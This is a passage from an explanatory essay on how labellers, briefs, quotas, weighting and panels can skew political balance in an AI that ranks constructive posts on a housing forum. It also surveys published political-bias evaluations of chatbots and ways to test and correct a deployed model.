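*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, measures constructiveness by five criteria. A language model splits a review into separate comments and gives each comment 0 to 2 points per criterion: giving clear guidance, pointing to something specific, backing up its claims, proposing a solution, and keeping a professional tone. The comment's score is its total divided by 10.

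Simply adding up the points is a value judgement too. On the housing site, a rude post with a detailed, well-argued alternative would score 0.8, while a friendly post about what it's like to live beside a building site might score 0.4 because it proposes nothing. The client also has to decide whether first-hand experience counts as evidence. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* offers some support for counting it, as it reviews research that lists personal stories among the signs of a constructive comment.

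In the brief, the client could ask whether a post responds to a point about the scheme, whether it offers a checkable fact or a first-hand account, and whether it insults anyone. The client can try these questions on a few hundred posts from each side before the main work starts. If far more posts from one side fail a question, the client should find out why before adopting it, though the difference doesn't prove that the question is unfair.

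Criteria still leave room for judgement. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of AI answers about politically framed news, gave labellers a manual that listed nine kinds of bias, but agreement among the five people who judged each fact was only 0.458. Some of the nine categories, such as "slant" and "spin", are about as hard to define as "bias" itself. Asking purely factual questions has a different drawback. Balagopalan and colleagues showed that the resulting model can be harsher than the people it imitates.

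A brief's wording can also change how much groups of labellers disagree. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic backgrounds label arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines, and found that the amount of bias varied widely between the sets. A client could therefore pilot two versions of its brief with people from both sides and choose the one that leads to less disagreement. It would also have to check that this version still measures what it wants, because a brief can increase agreement by asking an easier but less relevant question.

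### Settling the hard cases

Some cases need a ruling from the client. Dencker and colleagues write in their guide that calling someone a racist without justification isn't constructive, but that a reasoned argument for the same claim is. They also allow a text to be both hateful and constructive. Without rulings like these, labellers might let their sympathies decide. The client can check a ruling by reversing the sides. For example, if sarcasm about the council counts as disrespect, sarcasm about the residents' association should too.

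Labellers need a way to pass on hard cases. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) recommends a category such as "uncertain", because without one labellers may choose at random or "let their bias take over". But labellers may not use it. Eckman and colleagues, in their paper comparing labelling with surveys, describe an experiment that gave half the labellers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. Labellers who don't notice that they are making a judgement call won't flag it, so the client should also review posts on which supporters and opponents of the scheme disagree.

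Labellers may not read the rulings. Survey respondents tend to skip instructions, and seldom click on a definition when they think they already know the word. "Constructive" is a word people think they know. The course notes by Eckman and colleagues recommend showing definitions on the screen where people answer, and testing the instructions on a few labellers first. Examples help, but survey respondents who see only common examples become more likely to overlook rare cases. The brief should therefore include unusual cases from both sides.

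### Random draws and quotas

A labeller who searches the pool for posts can favour one side without rejecting any from the other. To prevent this, the client's software can draw posts at random and require a decision on each one. The labeller's values can still affect those decisions, but not which posts the labeller sees. The client also gets a record of every rejection.

Drawing posts at random takes more reading. If one post in eight is constructive, labellers have to read about 8,000 to find 1,000 good examples. At 30 seconds each, that is about 67 hours of work, or 200 hours if three people judge every post. Searching for promising posts would be much quicker, so a client might use random draws for only part of the data and compare the results.

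A quota fixes the number of posts from each side, for example 6,250 in favour and 6,250 against. Equal numbers are one meaning of "equal treatment", but a quota can conflict with applying one standard to every post. Suppose 15% of the posts in favour and 10% of those against are truly constructive. The pool then has only 5,000 constructive posts against the scheme, and the labeller would have to fill the other 1,250 places with posts that don't meet the standard.

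Quotas also control only the number of posts from each side, so a labeller could meet them by choosing the best posts from one side and mediocre ones from the other. Drawing posts at random within each side makes this harder. Someone also has to sort the posts by side beforehand, including ones that are hard to classify, such as a post that supports new homes but on a different site.

### Hiding who wrote the post

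People judge political statements partly by who made them. In a study described in *Data Bias Management* (2023), Republican voters rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than Democratic voters did, and the reverse was true of statements by Democratic politicians. An obvious remedy is to remove names, party labels and profile pictures before labelling.

van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested this with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read sentences about policy and said what position the party took. Some sentences were clear, such as one saying that immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as one saying that many immigrants were crossing the border. Half the participants saw the party's name and the others saw only "X".

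Hiding the name did not reduce the effect of participants' ideological distance from the party in either country. But that distance had almost no overall effect to begin with, so there was little bias to remove. For the vague sentences, the correct answer was that the sentence took no position. In an exploratory analysis, hiding the name raised correct answers on these sentences by about 15 percentage points. The share of people who read a position into them fell only from 85% to 80%, and on immigration, hiding the name made this mistake more common.

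Hiding writers' names takes little effort and is probably worth doing when labellers might recognise them. It can't hide which side a post about housing takes, because that is clear from the argument. It can also remove information the labeller needs, since a claim about waiting times at the local surgery is more credible when it comes from the doctor who runs it.

### Recording the reason

A client learns more from a rejection if the labeller says which rule the post broke. It can then check whether labellers cite "disrespect" more often for one side's posts than for the other's. But a labeller may decide to reject a post first and look for a reason afterwards.

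Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, try to prevent this by hiding the final categories from labellers. Labellers mark which criteria apply to each text, and the researchers later convert the criteria into labels. To test the method, the researchers had one pair of people label 200 sentences as subjective or objective in the usual way, while another pair picked from 12 criteria without seeing those two categories.

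Agreement on the final labels was somewhat lower with the new method (0.46 and 0.58 in the two batches) than with the usual one (0.54 and 0.62). Agreement on the exact criteria was only 0.29 and 0.39. So people often reached the same label for different reasons, which ordinary labelling would not have shown. The pair who worked in the usual way said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences.

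The new method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes without it. The study had only two people in each group, which is too few to show whether the method reduces bias. Labellers can also sometimes guess the categories. For example, anyone on the housing project would realise that "contains an insult" counts against a post. A quicker compromise would be to ask labellers for reasons on a random tenth of the posts.

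### Mixed panels

If supporters and opponents of the scheme lean equally far in opposite directions, an evenly split panel cancels the leaning out. Let $s$ and $o$ be the shares of supporters and opponents on the panel, and $b$ the size of each person's leaning. If everyone else is neutral, the average label is off by

$$(s - o)\,b$$

Panels of labellers are rarely balanced by default. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that the labellers of one well-known dataset of offensive posts were 63% liberal and 20% conservative. If liberals and conservatives lean equally far in opposite directions and the other labellers lean neither way, averaging all their labels would leave 43% of a typical liberal labeller's leaning in the dataset.

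The 15 experts who labelled the data in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) all agreed, 13 of them strongly, that gay people should be free to live as they choose. A model trained on their labels showed political bias towards well-known politicians. The paper gives the labellers' politics as the most likely cause, but not a proven one, partly because their economic views varied. The study also had no mixed panel for comparison.

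Even if labellers are recruited from both sides, letting them choose their tasks can bias the data. For example, Eckman and colleagues suggest that someone with strong views on bicycle safety may be keener to label photographs of blocked bike lanes and quicker to see a violation in them. A supplier can reduce this bias by assigning the work itself, though labellers should still be able to refuse tasks. It should also spread the posts among many people, so that no one person's judgement dominates the dataset.

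The client has to decide which divisions to balance. A panel split evenly over the housing scheme might still consist entirely of homeowners. Balancing every trait that could matter would take a very large panel, so it makes sense to start with the division most likely to affect the labels.

### Screening and declared interests

A client can reduce bias by excluding labellers with strong views only if people report their views honestly and those views predict their labels. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) used a statistical model that allowed for each labeller's habits, and estimated that Republicans were only about 1.05 times as likely as others to mark a typical opinion as "agree". Excluding Republicans would have removed many good labellers and very little bias.

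Screening also gives a lot of power to the person who sets the cutoff. If they see opposition to the homes as extreme and support as common sense, they will exclude more opponents. People with no view on the scheme may also know little about it. Testing candidates on matched pairs seems fairer.

Asking labellers about their interests is easier to justify than asking about their opinions. If the data concern a building project, a labeller who owns a house beside the site, works for the builder or belongs to a campaign group has a stake that others can understand and often check. The supplier can move that person to another project without judging their opinions. The same question should go to the supplier's managers and to whoever writes the brief. Experiments on whether such declarations improve labels are hard to find, and a declaration won't reveal a strong view held by someone with nothing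 to gain.

### Evidence and beliefs about others

A panel's judgements may converge if its members look at the evidence first. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings was 0.819 when they did no research, 0.876 when they searched for evidence and 0.904 when they reviewed evidence. But a correlation can't detect a constant gap, because it would be perfect even if liberals rated every item exactly one point higher than conservatives did. If the housing client supplies the evidence, its choice of which traffic survey to include could also favour one side.

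*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judged whether statements were arguments and then estimated how other people would judge them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the parties was 0.15 for their own judgements and 0.02 for their estimates in one experiment, and 0.14 and 0.01 in the other.

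This is the largest reduction in any of these studies, and the method requires only an extra question. It probably works because people know that others disagree with them. A supporter of the homes who likes a post and an opponent who dislikes it might both guess that about 60% of readers would call it constructive.

However, the estimates tended to overcorrect towards the middle. A post that nearly everyone would accept might get an estimate of 80%, which makes it harder to tell good posts from average ones. The method had an advantage only when each item had fewer than 19 labels, although this is true of most projects. The researchers tested it on a division they already knew about, so it may not help with one that labellers are unaware of.

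Asking labellers what most people would say creates a further problem if the brief is prescriptive, because the answer can differ from what the brief requires. Labellers may also share a mistaken idea of public opinion. The client could instead ask how a careful reader from the other side would apply the rule, but these experiments didn't test that question.

### Checks on an AI labeller

Before using an AI labeller, the client should have it explain "constructive" in its own words and apply the brief to hard cases the client has already settled. A poor explanation is a warning, since a better prompt often fails to correct a model's mistakes. The client should also vary the order of the answer options, because language models, like survey respondents, tend to favour the first one.

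Comparing several models will catch some errors, but not a leaning they share. In the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, party names moved four models' labels in the same direction, even though average agreement among the models was only about 0.61. Across the models, adding the far-right party's name made a negative label 17.2 percentage points more likely, and analysing each model separately gave consistent results. The models came from only two companies, and all learned from large amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up the same associations.

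Suppose three models each wrongly reject 20% of the opponents' constructive posts. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would wrongly reject about 10%. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would still wrongly reject 20%, and the models' decisions would match on every one of these posts.

The client therefore needs people with different views to label a random sample of each side's posts without seeing the AI's answers. Suppose people accept 30% of 500 opposing posts while the AI accepts 20%, because it rejects 50 posts that people accept. The estimated error is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13. The client can use this estimate to correct the total, but it doesn't show which posts outside the sample the AI wrongly rejected. To find those, people would have to read more of the AI's rejections.

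### Weighting the chosen posts

If the data are already skewed, engineers can give more weight to posts from the side with the lower selection rate. *Inverse-rate weighting* divides by that rate. The labeller chose 7,500 posts in favour at a rate of 15% and 5,000 against at a rate of 10%, so the weighted totals are

$$\frac{7{,}500}{0.15} = 50{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5{,}000}{0.10} = 50{,}000$$

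Each post in favour gets a weight of about 6.7 and each post against gets a weight of 10, which restores the pool's even split. During training, engineers multiply each example's error by its weight.

The method takes almost no extra work, but it relies on strong assumptions. The client must know the selection rates, and every kind of post must have had some chance of selection. Within each side, the chosen posts must be typical of the posts the client wants to represent. The target must also be right. If one side wrote more constructive posts and the brief calls for a single standard, weighting both sides to 50,000 introduces a skew.

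Weights can't restore material that the labeller never chose. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 opposing posts are neighbours' stories, and the labeller chooses none of them. Giving each of the 5,000 chosen posts a weight of 10 still brings the total to 50,000, but the weighted data contain no stories. A story's weight would be one divided by the share of stories chosen, which is zero, so no such weight exists. The client has to go back to the pool and collect some stories.

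Large weights also make the data less reliable. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted posts that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of post $i$. For the 12,500 housing posts, it gives 12,000, so weighting costs very little. If the labeller had chosen only 1% of the opposing posts, there would be 500 of them, each with a weight of 100. The 8,000 chosen posts would then be worth only 1,875, and any oddities in those 500 would have a large influence on the model.

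Engineers can weight labellers as well as posts. The course notes by Eckman and colleagues describe a simple way to do this for a population divided evenly into two types of people. If a tweet has nine labels from one type and three from the other, the engineer keeps six of the nine and counts each of the three twice. This balances the types, but it also doubles the influence of any mistakes among the three. Weighting works only if the engineer has measured the traits that affect the labels, and some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

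### Predicting each group separately

The constructiveness models used by Saltz and colleagues learn from the share of raters who called a comment constructive, so a comment that six of ten raters called constructive gets a label of 0.6. This preserves more information than a majority vote, but it doesn't show who disagreed. If the raters are evenly divided on an issue, a label of 0.5 could mean that half of each side called the comment constructive, or that all the supporters and none of the opponents did.

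Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, train a model to make a separate prediction for each group. They form groups in three ways: by clustering the reasons that labellers gave, by sorting labels into a standard list of human values, or by using labellers' backgrounds. In simplified form, the predicted probability that group $k$ accepts text $x$ is

$$\hat{p}_k(x) = \sigma\big(h(e(x) + v_k)\big)$$

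Here $e(x)$ is a list of numbers representing the text, $v_k$ is a list the model learns for the group, $h$ is a small network, and $\sigma$ turns its output into a probability. For most tasks, training also penalises the model when a group's average prediction differs from that group's actual labels. This is meant to make each group's predictions *calibrated*. For example, opponents should accept about 70% of the posts that the model predicts they have a 70% chance of accepting.

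The scores below measure how well each method ranks items, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the preference data, they measure how often the model picks the answer the labeller preferred.

| Data | Trained on majority labels only | Best other method tested | Parappan and Henao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations, grouped by background | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
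| Safety of AI-generated images, grouped by background | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Moral judgements, grouped by value | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Preferences between AI answers, grouped by value | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Calibration also improved. On the moral judgements, the average slope relating predictions to actual labels was 0.98, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.42 for the model trained on majority labels, which was badly overconfident. When the researchers assigned the labels on the chatbot conversations to random groups, the ranking score fell from 0.76 to 0.68, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.

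Part of the advantage over majority labels may come from information the model receives at test time. For the moral judgements, each label's group depends on the reason given for the label, and that reason can be almost enough to infer the label. For example, on putting an injured animal out of its misery, the reason for one label is a right to life and the reason for another is a right not to suffer. The chatbot result avoids this problem because its groups are based on labellers' backgrounds.

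Parappan and Henao also report that grouping people by five background traits removed 51% of the disagreement about the chatbot conversations, compared with 2% for gender alone. But these traits allow 120 combinations, and each conversation had only 60 labellers, so many groups would contain just one person. There can be no disagreement within a group of one, so some of the reduction is automatic.

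Someone has to specify which group's judgement such a model should predict. Parappan and Henao suggest that a user could do this, or that a system could show the predictions for several groups. The housing site has one page for everybody, so it has to combine the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents would call a post constructive, and the site promotes anything above 55%. If both groups count equally, the post scores 60% and is promoted. If the site weights the groups by their numbers in a town where 70% oppose the scheme, the post scores 52% and is not promoted. If the site requires both groups to approve, it uses the lower figure, 40%, and the post is again not promoted.

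Each of these rules is defensible, and the data can't show which is right. Using separate predictions therefore moves the value judgement from the labellers to whoever chooses the weights. This is an improvement if the site publishes its choice and residents can object to it. If an engineer sets the weights without telling anyone, the engineer's influence is as hidden as the labellers' was.

### Limits on clients, owners and suppliers

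The owner's influence should have limits, as the labellers' does. An owner who writes the brief, picks the examples and approves the finished dataset can introduce a bias at any stage, and nobody else will be able to notice. It is safer to give these jobs to different people. The client writes the brief, the supplier's labellers choose and label the posts, and someone who did neither job compares the results for the two sides before the engineers use the data.

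The method tested by Ruggeri and colleagues includes a small separation of this kind, because the people who apply the criteria don't decide which label each criterion leads to. On the housing site, the person who decides that complaints about parking are unconstructive shouldn't also check whether that rule is fair.

Separating roles takes time and money, and a small site may not have three suitable people. Such a site could ask one resident from each side to check a random sample. Separating roles also fails if the approver depends on the owner for their job or sees only the finished labels. The approver needs access to the rejected posts and the right to delay a release.

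The client should also log every change to the brief, the pool, the panel, the weights and the threshold. Each entry should record who asked for the change, when, why, and how it changed each side's selection rate on a fixed sample of posts. If the owner asks for a rule excluding complaints about parking, the supplier can apply it to that sample and record how many good posts it removes from each side. The owner may still insist on the rule, but couldn't later claim not to have known its effect.

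Opinion polling offers a precedent for disclosing how data were collected. Since 2014, polling firms that join the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative have agreed to disclose, on request, details such as a survey's sponsor, question wording and weighting. Eckman and colleagues report that members' polls have been more accurate than other firms', although this may be because careful firms are more willing to join. They also found that none of the documentation standards they reviewed for AI datasets included this kind of detail about data collection.

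A log can't capture what the owner tells the supplier in conversation. The contract can require labellers to follow only written instructions, and name someone they can tell if they receive any other kind. This also protects the labellers, who might otherwise be blamed for a bias that the owner requested.

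## Testing and correcting a system already in use

Many clients never see the labellers or their data. They buy a finished model, or inherit one whose records have disappeared, and can only test how it behaves. Suppose the housing site's new owner has inherited a model like this. It scores every post from 0 to 1, and the site promotes posts that score 0.70 or more.

### Tests from outside

The owner can test the model with matched pairs, as a client would test a labeller, and can detect smaller leans from scores than from yes-or-no labels. Suppose that in 200 pairs, the version in favour of building scores 0.04 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is $0.15/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.011$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.06. The practical effect depends on how many real posts score close to 0.70, because a difference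 of 0.04 there can decide whether anyone reads a post.

This result doesn't show where the lean came from. The labellers may have caused it, but it may also have come from pretraining, a later round of training, or the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task). The owner can test the system prompt by running the same pairs with and without it, and can also test the starting model if it is available. If the starting model already shows a gap of 0.03 when given the same brief, most of the lean was probably there before the labelling. Even the remaining 0.01 could come from the brief, the pool or the training method. To isolate the labellers' effect, someone would have to train the same model again on the same posts with other people's labels.

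Live traffic gives the owner far more posts to compare, but they aren't matched. In this invented month, the two sides write different kinds of post:

| Kind of post | In favour, promoted | Against, promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Cites figures | 320 of 800 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Tells a neighbour's story | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All posts | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

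Supporters do much better overall, yet opponents do slightly better within each kind. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a catalogue of ways to verify AI systems, cites it as a reason the choice of subgroups can determine the result of a bias test. The reversal doesn't show that the model is fair. If the brief values first-hand stories as much as figures, the model's preference for figures is itself the problem.

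A panel with members from each side can judge a random sample of all the posts, including those the site didn't promote, without seeing the model's scores. The owner can then compare how often the model fails to promote posts from each side that the panel judged good. This measures the harm more directly than comparing promotion rates does, but it is no better at identifying the cause.

The same tests should be repeated after every update, because a supplier can change a model without telling its customers. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI quizzes chatbots every day and publishes their answers. The housing site could rerun its matched pairs, keeping some private so that the supplier can't train on them. Small changes in the results may be due to chance. If the model treats both versions alike in 94% of 400 pairs before an update and in 92% of 400 new pairs afterwards, the difference is only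 slightly larger than its standard error. A larger change is evidence of the labellers' influence only if the supplier changed only the labels, which is rare.

### Equal approval

The owner can also ask people on each side of the dispute to judge the results, but it then needs a rule for combining their opinions. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes one called *maximum equal approval*. Under this rule, the same percentage of each side should say that an answer on a controversial topic fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

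Suppose 80% of the housing scheme's supporters and 40% of its opponents approve of one answer about it, while 62% of supporters and 60% of opponents approve of another. The average approval is almost the same, 60% and 61%. Under Stray's definition, the second answer is preferable because the gap between the two sides is 2 points instead of 40. The second answer is also preferable to one that only 30% of each side liked, even though that answer has no gap, because more people on both sides approve of the second.

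Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the rule precise. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of answer $y$. First discard every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, $P$. Then choose

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

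Along the frontier, an answer can gain approval from one side only by losing some from the other. If approval varies smoothly, and each side has answers it likes more than the other side does, both sides approve equally at exactly one point on the frontier. But researchers can test only a few answers, so they have to choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

The study tested the idea on 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. Five models answered questions adapted from Reddit posts, and GPT-5.4 also wrote answers arguing for each side and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree".

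| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers were almost as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. Grok's leans on different issues also offset each other in its average, since liberals preferred its answers on abortion and conservatives preferred its answers on deportation. The balanced answer was best by the equal-approval rule on 60% of the issues. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their own side.

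One objection to the rule is that people may approve of a misleading answer. Suppose opponents of the homes claim that the council forged its traffic survey, but the records show that it didn't. An answer that treats the forgery as an open question might win 62% approval from one side and 60% from the other, while an accurate answer wins 80% and 40%. The rule would then choose the misleading answer. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, and argue that most real controversies involve values as well as facts. They also expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research to test. Until it is tested, a client would do better to check the facts first and compare approval only among accurate answers.

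Presenting both sides can also lend weight to a view that hardly anyone holds. The paper suggests including a position when enough people hold it, however weak its arguments seem. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but it would also let in popular falsehoods. Requiring both sides may also lead a system to avoid answering. From 1949, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and many people believe it led them to avoid such issues, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

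Other critics object to treating unequal sides equally. If a wealthy builder faces a few tenants, equal approval may preserve the builder's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that the rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. The rule can also sacrifice a lot of approval on one side for a small gain on the other. If one answer is approved by 80% of one side and 40% of the other, and a second by 41% of each, the rule selects the second, which lowers the first side's approval by 39 points and raises the other's by one.

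Stray argues against the simpler standard that an AI should never change anyone's political views, because good evidence sometimes should change people's minds, and a model trained to prevent any change would have to hide that evidence or argue against it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality is unachievable and not always desirable, though developers can approximate it. Equal approval seems most useful as one such approximation. For the housing site, people from each side could rate whether the ten most prominent posts fairly include their view. Their ratings would reveal a lopsided page, but not whether a labeller, the brief or the threshold caused the imbalance.

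### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a lower score means less bias.

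The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 for bias, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias. Neutral questions produced little bias and emotionally charged ones produced more. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That percentage is of responses on every subject, so if only one response in 1,000 concerned politics, it would equal a tenth of the political responses.

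*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tests models with matched prompts. A tester asks a model for the same thing from opposing perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Another model then judges whether the two responses are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. In a test of 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

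Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Even so, the graders sometimes applied the standard differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

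Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came mainly from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to persuade the user. According to the card, scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because Anthropic has changed the evaluation, so a client should compare two versions only on the same test.

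Both companies wrote their own standards, chose the questions and used their own models as graders. Anthropic also trains Claude towards the quality that its test measures. The results help track whether a company is meeting its own goal, but people who reject that goal need other evidence.

### Why outside tests disagree

The Washington Post gave models more than two dozen political questions written by academic researchers and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments, while more than 90% of Gemini's presented both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus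 4.8 presented only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. The Post asked each question five times and found the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable.

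Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden found much milder political leanings when they used longer, more ordinary tasks. Before the 2026 Swedish election, they had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that the texts favoured no single party and that GPT's were mostly neutral. Only Grok stood out clearly, on migration, crime and gender.

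The design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that a test through its developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

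These studies used different models and countries, but the answer format probably explains much of the disagreement. A model with room for several paragraphs can describe both sides, one limited to 30 words may have to leave something out, and one that must name a candidate has no neutral option. A client should therefore choose the test that most resembles its own system. The housing model only scores posts for the site to promote or not, so good results on long answers would be weak evidence that its rankings are fair.

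Like the housing owner's own tests, none of these can separate the labellers' influence from that of pretraining or the system prompt.

### Corrections, from cheapest to most expensive

Before changing anything, the owner should write down the target, such as a gap of less than 0.01 on matched pairs, and set aside test posts that the person making the correction can't see. Otherwise that person could keep adjusting the model until its results looked right to them.

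The easiest correction is a new instruction. In the study by Stray and colleagues, telling GPT to give each side a paragraph almost closed the gap in approval. Anthropic also finds that its system prompt can make a substantial difference, although it doesn't work every time. But an instruction can introduce its own bias. "Give extra weight to residents' experience" sounds fair but would probably help the opponents. The owner can test the wording by reversing the sides, as with a ruling in the brief, and then run matched pairs on a different dispute, such as a new road. If the instruction makes the system favour one side there, it is too broad. A small model trained only to score posts may not accept instructions at all.

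Changing the threshold also takes little work. If the model scores opponents' posts 0.04 too low, the site could promote them from 0.66 upwards and leave the supporters' threshold at 0.70. To check this, a mixed panel can judge the opponents' posts that score between 0.66 and 0.70 and the supporters' posts that score between 0.70 and 0.74. If the panel finds about 65% of each group constructive, the two thresholds impose a similar standard. If it finds 45% of the opponents' posts and 65% of the supporters' posts constructive, the correction is too large and favours opponents.

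Separate thresholds have other drawbacks. The site has to sort every post by side, and users may reasonably dislike a rule that depends on their opinion. If the model undervalues neighbours' stories but treats other opposing posts fairly, a lower threshold for all opponents also gives those other posts an advantage they don't need. The panel should therefore report its results for each kind of post.

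Further training on balanced data changes the model itself, but in experiments on removing a learned preference, a balanced mixture didn't always restore balance. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is that it isn't Claude's place to "push humans to challenge their perspectives". A teacher or a campaigner might disagree with that, so training for neutrality can also teach a contested view of what an assistant should do.

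For the housing model, people from both sides should write and approve the new examples. A different mixed group should then test the result, including on subjects the new examples didn't cover. This group should also check that the model can still distinguish good posts from bad ones, since a model that gave every post the same score would show no gap.

Retraining without the suspect examples costs more and requires the owner to have the original data. Influence functions can suggest which examples to review, but reviewers should use the brief to decide which to remove, without knowing how each removal would change the model's lean. They should also record how many posts they remove from each side. Engineers should train a comparison model after removing the same number of examples at random. If its lean changes as much as the retrained model's, the suspect labels probably weren't the cause.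 If removing the suspect examples reduces the lean much more over several runs, that is some of the best evidence a client can get that those examples contributed to it. Retraining this way still can't remove a lean that came from pretraining.

Withdrawing the model is the last resort, and something has to replace it. Showing the newest posts first favours whichever side posts most often, even though it looks neutral. The previous ranking may have been biased too. The owner should run the same tests on the replacement. It should also decide beforehand what result would justify withdrawal, so that it can't keep a biased model because the bias is convenient. The owner could instead withdraw the model only from threads about the housing scheme and keep using it elsewhere.

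Some corrections are public. Anthropic fixed the refusals that had troubled the CDC, and Claude's score for even-handedness rose between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither account attributes the problem to particular labellers. In a complete audit, an outsider would trace a bias to the labels, have them corrected and test the model again. The evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic, the Post and Chalmers don't add up to such an audit.

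### What a client can ask of a supplier

A client should ask for a record of where the data came from, who labelled it, and what instructions they had. Large developers publish little of this. Anthropic's 2026 system card describes Claude's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also says that workers hired through outside platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its short sections on data and crowd workers omit the number of workers, their instructions and how often they disagreed. A supplier could provide that information without naming anyone.

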